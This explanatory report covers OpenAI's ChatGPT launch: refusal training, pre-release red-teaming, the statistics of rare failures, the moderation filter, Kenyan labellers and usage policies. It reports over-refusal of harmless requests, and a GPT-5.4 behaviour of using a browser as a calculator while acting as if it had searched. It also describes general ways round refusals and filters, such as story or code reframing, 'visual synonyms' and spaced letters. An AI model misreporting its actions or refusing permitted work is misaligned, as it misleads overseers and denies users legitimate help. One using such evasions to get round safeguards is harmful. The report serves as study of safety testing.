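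The older data may have worked against the new refusals, since raters had produced it under instructions to put helpfulness first. The effect was probably small, because Ouyang and colleagues marked only 0.9 percent of the prompts in the demonstration data as sensitive, and OpenAI may have removed or rewritten the worst examples.

OpenAI was more confident about the result than its published evidence justified. The launch post credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gives no figures. The InstructGPT experiments support the claim about untruthful outputs. They showed only a modest reduction in harmful outputs, and only when the model was instructed to be respectful, so the claim about harmful outputs must rest mostly on ChatGPT's newer refusal training or on tests the post does not describe.

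### Why refusals were uneven

Agarwal told Heaven that through training on human preferences ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior". The written guidelines and Leike's account show that refusals were requested, so "automatically" must describe how the model learned them. Raters ranked refusals above harmful answers in a limited number of examples, and the training extended the pattern to other requests.

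OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) compares training the model to training a dog and explains that the company could not write instructions for every possible input. The company's guidelines for raters outlined "a few categories", and the model generalised from the raters' feedback on examples, so a programmer could not look up which requests it would refuse, as they could with a rule in ordinary software. Some of the guidance was specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some was much broader, such as not taking sides on controversial topics. OpenAI held weekly meetings with the raters to settle questions.

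A model that learns refusals this way should refuse most reliably when a request resembles those the raters saw, and less reliably as the wording, language or setting becomes less familiar. The InstructGPT data suggests there may have been few relevant examples. Only 0.9 percent of about 12,700 demonstration prompts, or a little over 100, were sensitive. The share was higher in the ranking data, at 6.9 percent, or about 2,300 prompts. But "sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political opinions, and many of these prompts would not have called for a refusal. ChatGPT's new conversations presumably added more examples, but the launch post does not give their number.

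InstructGPT had already shown how thin data leads to gaps. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought this happened because few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had not learned to challenge them. Yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in the rater data. The ability to carry out requests can therefore generalize well beyond the training examples. If refusals generalize less widely, there will be some harmful requests that the model can carry out but has not learned to decline. The experiments did not test this directly, but it could plausibly explain why a request the model refuses in plain English might succeed as a story or a piece of code.

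The same process also causes refusals of harmless requests, as Ouyang and colleagues had feared. A question about the history of a poison shares many words with a request to poison someone, and a model trained to be cautious may refuse both. In February 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT refused some harmless requests and still answered some harmful ones. Showing raters more refusals could prevent some of the harmful answers but make the model refuse more harmless requests.

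ChatGPT also handled politics poorly. John Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe its political views, and that better decisions when collecting the training data could have reduced the problem.

Agarwal's other reason for confidence was that GPT-3.5 had already been in use and was "safe enough". That experience was useful, but most of it came from a business in which OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, so it was less informative about how the model would behave when anyone could question it directly. OpenAI also had no list of what the model would refuse, so it could find the gaps only by testing the model.

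According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), models were still "quite brittle" after RLHF and sometimes misbehaved where the instructions to raters had not been specific enough. For its next model, GPT-4, OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, in which a GPT-4 classifier checks an answer against a written rubric. During training, GPT-4 earned extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe.

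The written rules have since become much more detailed. By 2025 OpenAI maintained a long public document, the Model Spec, which *SpecEval* (2025) describes as covering everything from explicit safety constraints to traits such as empathy. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on the text of its safety rules so that they can apply the rules to requests unlike those in the training examples. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it began rewarding the most helpful answer within safe limits, instead of training the model to either comply fully or refuse outright.

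## Red-teaming and evaluation before release

Almost everything public about how OpenAI tested ChatGPT before its release comes from interviews with staff, because the company published no test results.

### The known tests

The longest test was a private beta. John Schulman told Heaven that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months and liked the product. Jan Leike described an early-access programme in which trusted users gave feedback, which may have been the same test. The 50 or so friends and family members and the 200 testers whom Greg Brockman remembered paying were probably also part of it, though no account connects these groups.

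A beta of this kind works well for finding faults that ordinary people meet often, such as long-winded answers, but it reveals little about abuse because few friends and trusted users would attempt any. These testers also used earlier versions, so they could not notice faults that later training introduced.

Red-teaming can find problems that a friendly beta test misses. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did similar testing. "Everybody" is hard to reconcile with the Atlantic passage, quoted by Willison, in which many employees, including some in safety functions, did not notice the launch. Leike may have been exaggerating, or employees may have tested the chatbot without knowing when it would be released. Even if all 300 employees took part, they were a narrow sample of its future users.

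OpenAI also ran evaluations, which are sets of test prompts with scored answers. Schulman said the team worried most about factuality, because the model tended to fabricate things. InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so the team decided that ChatGPT would be ready if it did better than those models on factuality and other safety issues. Schulman said that, based on "our limited evaluations", it seemed "a bit more factual and safe".

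Testers need a lot of data to establish a small improvement. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of test prompts and its successor to 0.5 percent. Testers would need about 4,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With a few hundred, chance could easily make the worse model look better. Schulman did not say how many prompts OpenAI used.

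Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT produced "certain unwanted outputs" in testing, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. She said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

### What OpenAI did not document

OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known faults in its launch post. It did not say who had tested the model, how long they had tested it, which subjects they had covered, how often the model had failed, or what result would have stopped the release.

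ChatGPT also launched without a system card, a published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites cards with red-teaming details for DALL·E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4's image features, DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and o1, but none for ChatGPT. By 2024 OpenAI had become quite open about its red-teaming, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists dozens of red-teamers by name.

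Ahmad and colleagues also describe how OpenAI organises outside red-teaming. Staff decide which risks to look for, what expertise testers need and which version of the model to give them, then supply an interface and written instructions. Testers record each prompt and answer, along with the type and severity of any fault, and OpenAI turns the findings into evaluations it can repeat on later models. The outside groups that tested ChatGPT may have worked this way, but nobody has said whether they did.

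The same paper recommends outside testing particularly when a model offers a new form of interaction, even if it is not much more capable than earlier models. ChatGPT fits that description well because it put a familiar model behind a new chat page.

Without that record, outsiders could not tell whether testers had missed the faults users found in December or had seen and accepted them. Missed faults would call for better testing, and accepted ones for a stricter standard. Jailbreaks seem closer to the second case. Leike said the team had known before the release that they were possible, and Agarwal said they were not something OpenAI had "completely missed".

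### Two accounts of the preparation

Heaven writes that the team "did not do anything different" for this release because it had built ChatGPT with familiar techniques and thought its existing standard was sufficient. The Verge describes a more rushed process, in which the system's security vulnerabilities were still untested two weeks before launch and the team then concentrated on red-teaming.

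Heaven's sentence is his own summary, and a few lines later he quotes Leike on the "additional" red-teaming for ChatGPT. It makes most sense as a claim that the standard had not changed. That is consistent with what Christina Kim, The Verge's source, remembered of the team's last two weeks, since a team can work very hard to check a product against an old standard. Schulman's beta of several months does not contradict her either, because friendly use is not a security test.

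Kim's point about security raises a further doubt. The Verge explains red-teaming as stress testing for "potential safety problems", which suggests people typing hostile prompts and reading the answers. That finds bad answers, but it will not usually find a fault in the login system or in the code that keeps users' conversations separate. Finding those faults takes a different kind of examination, often by different people, and neither article mentions one.

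The late start also limited what red-teaming could change. Two weeks is enough to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but leaves little time to collect new rankings from raters, retrain the model and test it again. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers got around DALL·E 2's defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. No one in the ChatGPT interviews describes a comparable fix.

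### "Already safe enough"

Schulman wanted ChatGPT to be somewhat better than the models already available. Agarwal was a little less demanding, reasoning that GPT-3.5 had already been released and was "already safe enough", and that ChatGPT had the same faults. In practice, ChatGPT had to be no worse than GPT-3.5 to be released.

There is a good case for this standard. A release adds danger only if it lets people do harm that they could not do before. Withholding ChatGPT would not have stopped a fraudster who wanted help with a deceptive email in October 2022, because he could already ask a GPT-3.5 model in OpenAI's Playground. If he switched to ChatGPT and it refused more often, the release might even have helped. The standard was also practical, because nobody had an agreed measure of how safe a chatbot must be, but a company can run the same test on any two models. And Schulman was right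 that a company can't wait for a perfect system.

Comparing models does not account for how many people use them. If a model gives a harmful answer in a share $r$ of conversations, and people hold $N$ conversations, the expected number of harmful answers is $rN$. OpenAI compared $r$ for the two models. If ChatGPT had halved $r$ while $N$ grew a hundredfold, the expected number would still have grown fiftyfold.

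The share $r$ also depends on who is asking. Most people who used GPT-3.5 directly were developers, who had some idea what a language model was. ChatGPT's users would include schoolchildren, people looking for medical advice and a large number who came to try to break it. The argument about the fraudster does not cover someone who believes a false answer about a medicine and would never have opened the Playground, because the danger was new for that person.

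GPT-3.5's good record owed something to OpenAI's application reviews, but it also came partly from a model trained differently from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's launch-day report distinguishes two GPT-3.5 models for developers. OpenAI had trained the older one, davinci-002, on written demonstrations and highly scored answers. The newer one, davinci-003, arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT and, like it, used full RLHF. InstructGPT had become more toxic under hostile instructions only after reinforcement learning, so experience with davinci-002 was useful but indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

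The standard for "safe enough" was not high either. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* later showed that GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48 percent of the time when given sentence openings from a standard toxicity test, compared with 0.73 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI published these figures less than four months after judging GPT-3.5 an adequate benchmark.

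### What a small test can miss

Size matters to the test as well as to the harm. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not measure ChatGPT. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, so that its probability is $p = 0.00001$. The chance that it appears at least once in $n$ test conversations is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.01, so a test of that size has about a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. The same fault would appear about 100 times in ten million conversations. Kevin Roose reported that ChatGPT had five million visits a day. At one conversation per visit, it would have reached ten million conversations in two days.

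The calculation also works in reverse, to show what a clean test can establish. If testers see no failures in $n$ conversations, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5 percent of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this gives:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If testers see no failures in 1,000 conversations, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A fault just under that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times in ten million conversations. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

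OpenAI's beta was probably too small to rule out rare failures. If all 50 friends and family members had held ten conversations a day for 60 days, far more use than Liam Fedus remembered, they would have had 30,000 conversations. Even if every one had gone well, the failure rate could still have been 1 in 10,000.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use and that testers recognise every failure. OpenAI's friends did not resemble the public, and a made-up fact can look sound. Red-teamers deliberately write hostile prompts instead of sampling at random. This makes rare faults much more likely to appear, so a small red team can find faults that a large beta would miss. But their results do not measure how often the public will meet a fault, which OpenAI also needed to know to estimate how many reports, complaints and abusers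 to expect.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Leike, by then at Anthropic, describes a way to predict rare harmful answers from small tests. A model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the hundredth attempt, so the researchers estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer instead of recording one success or failure. The highest of these probabilities rose regularly enough as they added prompts that they could extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

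A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the method did not exist in 2022. Jones and colleagues could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, but only by assuming that test prompts come from the same population as real ones. Tests by developers and friends would not meet that assumption for a public release.

### GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI had dealt with the problem before by gradually expanding access to GPT-3 and later to DALL·E 2. It also tested both models before giving people access. Ahmad and colleagues mention a preliminary risk assessment for GPT-3 and outside red-teaming for DALL·E 2.

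With gradual access, each group of users serves as a test for the next. A fault that appears in 1 of 100,000 conversations has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a first stage of 100,000 conversations, and a 95 percent chance in 300,000. The company would probably learn of it after a few cases instead of a hundred, provided that somebody was watching and had the authority to stop the next stage.

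OpenAI had time to test GPT-4 with outside experts before releasing it. It began recruiting them in August 2022, as soon as the model was trained. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. Over several rounds, they tested early versions and then versions with some safeguards in place. OpenAI also built automatic tests to measure how readily successive versions produced hate speech or advice on self-harm and crime.

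OpenAI used some of the experts' findings in training. After they got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, OpenAI collected more data to teach GPT-4 to refuse such requests. The non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its release. The dates allow for about seven months of testing, but City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts it at six months.

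This exercise was much better than ChatGPT's, but it had weaknesses, and OpenAI admitted several. The testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and were unusually well educated. OpenAI said their work was not a comprehensive evaluation, and jailbreaks still worked on the finished model. Dan Hendrycks, a member of the red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that "we need much more robust safety evaluations". He was worried about plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services. OpenAI added them within weeks of the launch, after the red team had tested the model.

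| Release | Testing before release | How access widened | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Preliminary risk assessment | Approved customers, with a waiting list until November 2021 | No |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Outside red-teaming | 200 people, then 1,000 a week, then a paid test version, then everyone | Yes |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Beta of a few months, red-teaming by staff and outside groups, limited evaluations | Everyone on the first day | No |
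| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than 50 outside experts, automatic tests, six to seven months | Selected early customers from August 2022, public release in March 2023 | Yes |

OpenAI was already recruiting experts to red-team GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT, so it knew how to organise a long outside test. It reserved that test for GPT-4, the more capable model, and tested ChatGPT only briefly before opening it to the public.

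Testing GPT-4 for longer than ChatGPT made sense for some dangers. A model that knows little chemistry can't help a poisoner much, however many people use it, and GPT-4 knew more. But false answers and bad advice do harm in proportion to how many people receive them. For those risks, there was a strong case for giving ChatGPT the longer test, and OpenAI missed it partly because it expected so few users.

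### Testing in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI gave testers less time with later models than with GPT-4. According to City AM, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now had days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the same report, says that the report cited eight people familiar with the work and that OpenAI had also cut testing resources.

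When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for. That update had drawn criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Obsolete also reported that Agarwal now led the company's Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson said the group decided which safeguards a model needed.

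By the standards of 2025, ChatGPT's two-week sprint no longer looks unusually short. Days of testing in 2025 are not quite comparable with months in 2022, because automated tests can now put more prompts to a model in an afternoon than 50 experts could write in a season. But an outside chemist or lawyer still needs time to think of something the automated tests don't cover, and a short deadline cuts that time.

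A newer method addresses the difference between testers and the public. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing details that identify the user, and deleting the old model's last reply. The unreleased model writes a new reply, and an automatic grader checks it for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI can compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

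Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. In the categories where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54 percent of the time. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but its worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. In 35 of every 100,000 replies, the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the simulation had predicted fewer than 2.

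The study is also relevant to the standard OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no more accurate on average. However, it beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Assuming that a new model will behave like the last one is therefore often right, but it tends to fail when behavior changes substantially, which is when a warning would be most useful.

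OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of one million. The method also needs records of earlier conversations similar to the ones to come, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results may not hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. In November 2022 OpenAI had developers' prompts and a small beta, but it lacked the large store of public conversations that opening ChatGPT in stages would have provided.

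In autumn 2026, OpenAI made several commitments about who tests its models and what gets documented. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its use inside the company before public release.

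OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This goes far beyond what the unnamed outside groups had in 2022. But OpenAI still writes the terms, and one of its principles gives it time to fix what assessors find before they publish. This protects users from people who might copy an attack, but it also means users learn of faults later.

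## The moderation filter and the rules of use

OpenAI could not find every fault in ChatGPT by testing it, so it also ran a moderation filter on live conversations and relied on written rules about what people could use its models for. It had developed both for its earlier business, whose customers were software developers.

### What the filter looks for

OpenAI released the filter in August 2022 as a free service that scores text for several kinds of unwanted content. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, developers could use it to check the output of OpenAI's models instead of building their own filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company made it.

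The filter gives each text eight scores. Five cover the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The version that developers got in August left out harassment, which still needed work. Sex education does not count as unwanted, and neither does quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. But "I will kill you" counts as violence, although it may be harmless in a novel.

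These categories covered only part of what OpenAI prohibited. Its rules also banned spam, malware and political campaigning, but the published filter had no category for these or for advice on committing crimes. A calmly worded guide to shoplifting contains no hate, sex or violence, so the filter would probably let it through. In such cases, ChatGPT's users depended on the model having been trained to refuse the request.

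### How OpenAI trained it

A filter learns from examples labelled by people, but unwanted text is rare in ordinary traffic. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats.

Markov and colleagues addressed this with active learning, in which the current version of the filter is used to help choose what people label next. They drew a large random sample of customers' text, masked personal details and ran the filter on it. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, which were probably unwanted, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. Annotators labelled these texts, and OpenAI trained a new version of the filter on the larger set and repeated the process.

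In an experiment with three such rounds, the researchers chose about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each time. About 40 percent of the texts chosen by active learning fell into at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4 percent of texts chosen at random. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03 to 0.67 percent, or from fewer than one text in 2,000 to about 13.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the labels' quality, because an annotator who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be correct 99.96 percent of the time. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten texts that annotators had labelled as unwanted and ten that the filter gave a probability above 50 percent. The researchers also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Where a model's score conflicted with a label, the label might be wrong.

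Some categories still had too few examples, so the researchers had GPT-3 write more, including forum posts about a teenager's self-harm. They used other invented examples to correct the filter's prejudice. An early version of the filter was highly confident that the words "black women" were hateful. The researchers wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The filter could learn from these examples that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself.

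The filter is a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each produce the score for one category. The software that uses the filter needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as unwanted.

### How accurate it was

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted texts that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more harmless text gets flagged too.

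Markov and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean the filter is right 80 percent of the time. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of unwanted text in the test, which is close to 0 for a rare category.

| Category | Public texts | Customers' texts |
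|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Hateful threats | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The scores for customers' texts come from an experimental version, so the two columns may not describe exactly the same model. In both, the filter was very good at recognising sexual content and much weaker on harassment and graphic violence. On the public texts, it outperformed Perspective API, the toxicity detector that OpenAI had used to test InstructGPT, in all four categories where the researchers could compare them. Perspective did better on most measures on a set of online comments labelled under a scheme closer to its own.

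That result points to a problem for ChatGPT, because a filter works best on the kind of text it was trained on. A version trained only on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm on customers' texts. Adding 69,000 invented examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled customer texts raised it to 0.62. A technique that discourages the filter from treating public and customer text differently helped a great deal without customer labels but very little with them.

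Those customers were mostly developers, whose prompts were often long and contained worked examples for the model to copy. The public's conversations with a chatbot were a new kind of text, and OpenAI had few to train on before 30 November, so the filter was probably less accurate on ChatGPT at first than these scores suggest.

The filter had a more obvious gap in languages other than English. Only about 5 percent of its training texts were in those languages, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it on them. Yet ChatGPT had many users in Japan from its first day. The filter was also weak on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, which are among the first things people try to get past a filter.

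### What its errors mean at scale

In the launch post, OpenAI said it was using the filter "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content." It asked users to report errors because it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. The post gives no error rates, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose people send a million messages and 1 percent, or 10,000, break the rules. If the filter catches 90 percent of these, it catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990,000 messages, it raises 19,800 false flags. Of its 28,800 flags, only 9,000 are right, or 31 percent. In general, if a share $s$ of messages breaks the rules, the filter's recall is $c$, and it flags a share $f$ of harmless messages, then:

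$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-s)\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on $s$. If $s$ were 3.4 percent, the share of unwanted text in the random samples from OpenAI's customers, 61 percent of the same filter's flags would be right. For self-harm alone, at 0.04 percent, fewer than 2 percent would be right.

Mistakenly blocking a message can do more harm than mistakenly showing a warning. A block denies the user an answer, and that person may be asking about self-harm because a friend is in danger. A warning only annoys the user for a moment, so a company can show many of them. It would make sense to warn at a low threshold and block at a high one, but OpenAI did not publish the thresholds it used for ChatGPT.

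Punishing users over a single flag would be even worse, so someone has to review the serious cases. Semafor reported in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old school moderation techniques* (December 2022) that OpenAI used both its own staff and outside people to monitor content. At five million visits a day and one message per visit, the illustrative filter would send them 144,000 flags a day.

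### The labellers in Kenya

Some of the people who helped train OpenAI's software to recognise abuse worked in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time investigation, that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with employees in Kenya. Some were graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT. The tool was very probably the filter that Markov and colleagues describe, or an early version of it, although they do not name the firms that supplied their annotators.

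OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said take-home pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said had to cover all its costs, including managers and infrastructure.

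Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. All four said the work had left them with mental scars. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read, and told Perrigo, "That was torture." They described counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material was limited. Markov and colleagues similarly wrote that counsellors vetted their annotators beforehand and that the annotators could stop at any point. If this passage refers to Sama, OpenAI was repeating its contractors' promises without checking them well enough.

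The documents also show how hard the labelling was. In March 2022 a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence when it begins with a rape but later becomes ambiguous about consent. Perrigo found no reply in the document. Without an answer, the worker had to guess, and the filter learned how to classify text from thousands of such decisions.

In February 2022, Sama started a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document listed 1,400 images, some under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, there had been a miscommunication, and it had not opened the files. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early and blamed the request for illegal material. Workers said managers gave them another reason, a Time article that February about Sama's moderation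 work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay the workers $2 more an hour. That would have doubled the pay of the best paid and cost about $24,000 before taxes.

In 2023 some of the workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate both companies, saying that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and had been paid too little. OpenAI acknowledged that the job was "challenging work", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. One worker, Naftali Wambalo, later told the American programme 60 Minutes that the pay was under $2 an hour even before tax, Business Today reported. In April 2026 a Kenyan labour court ruled for 187 former Facebook moderators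 in a case against Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), a summary of an allAfrica report. The ruling involves Sama and similar work, but does not concern the OpenAI contracts.

### Rules written for developers

OpenAI's usage policies worked alongside its reviews of developers' applications, so many of the rules were about products. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI made clear that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In June 2022, it sorted applications into categories and set requirements for each.

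OpenAI stopped approving applications in advance just before ChatGPT's launch. From 25 October 2022, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval. They still had to fill in a registration form with a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. They also had to send an identifier for each end user. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer called the new system "a sort of self-assessment". On 9 November, according to the same change log, OpenAI dropped registration as well and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods.

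The change was reasonable, because reviewing every application takes a lot of staff time and a developer can alter a product after it passes. But OpenAI had relied on monitoring without compulsory registration for only three weeks when it released ChatGPT.

On launch day, OpenAI had two sets of rules. The content policy covered what people generated, such as hate or malware, and applied as easily to someone typing into a chat page as to a company. The use case policy covered what developers could build. Its rules about product categories gave little guidance on what people could ask ChatGPT, since someone asking about a rash, for example, had not built anything.

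OpenAI merged the two policies on 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after the launch, and gave more specific guidance on what it prohibited in high-risk industries. By the end of March, OpenAI had also banned any content that exploits or harms children and warned that it would report such content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The rules did not allow users to pass off ChatGPT's text as written by a human.

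### The launch pop-up

Few people read a usage policy before trying a free chatbot, so most users got their main guidance from a pop-up window. OpenAI described this window while defending itself before Italy's data protection authority, and the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) summarises that account.

Before their first conversation, users saw warnings that ChatGPT might occasionally give incorrect information, harmful instructions or biased content, and that its knowledge was limited. OpenAI described it as a research preview that had safeguards but was not intended to give advice. It also told users that its trainers might read their conversations, and asked them not to share sensitive information.

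The warnings were frank and matched the limitations in the launch post. Their main weakness was that users saw them only once, before asking anything, but might get a false answer weeks later in the same confident tone as the true ones. The warning about advice was also easy to ignore, because the chat page accepted questions about a medicine or a lease as readily as any others.

OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT's interface was available only in English at launch, although the model could converse in many other languages. Someone could therefore use it in Italian without understanding the warnings. Children could also click past the warnings, since OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did not check users' ages.

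### The filter and the rules in 2026

The filter still works in much the same way. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes an internal version of the moderation service that checks prompts, replies and uploaded files. When it finds a problem, OpenAI usually warns the user or blocks the reply. OpenAI may also stop the user from sharing the conversation and, in rare cases, ban the account. People can report conversations shared with them, and software and trained reviewers examine the reports.

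The filter has become much better in languages other than English. In its European Union transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said that a version from that September scored 42 percent higher than the old one in an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. It improved in 98 percent of the languages tested, and its scores in Italian, Spanish, French, Chinese and several others were higher than the old version's score in English. The 42 percent figure does not mean that the filter made 42 percent fewer errors.

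The same report describes a system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings before OpenAI closes the account. This partly solves the problem of false flags. If the filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags all three of three particular harmless messages is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. In practice the errors are not independent, because someone who writes crime novels will repeatedly get high violence scores. OpenAI says that violations that could close an account usually come from a manual review, and that users can generally appeal to a person.

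The filter still flags safe outputs often enough that OpenAI has a help page about the problem. *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the company accepts some false flags to catch more harmful content.

The usage policies have changed more than the filter. Since 29 October 2025, a single set of policies, addressed directly to users, has covered all of OpenAI's products. It prohibits bypassing the company's safeguards and uninvited safety testing, so an attempted jailbreak now breaks the rules whatever its purpose. It also prohibits using the service to provide tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. In 2022, the pop-up only told people that ChatGPT was not meant for advice.

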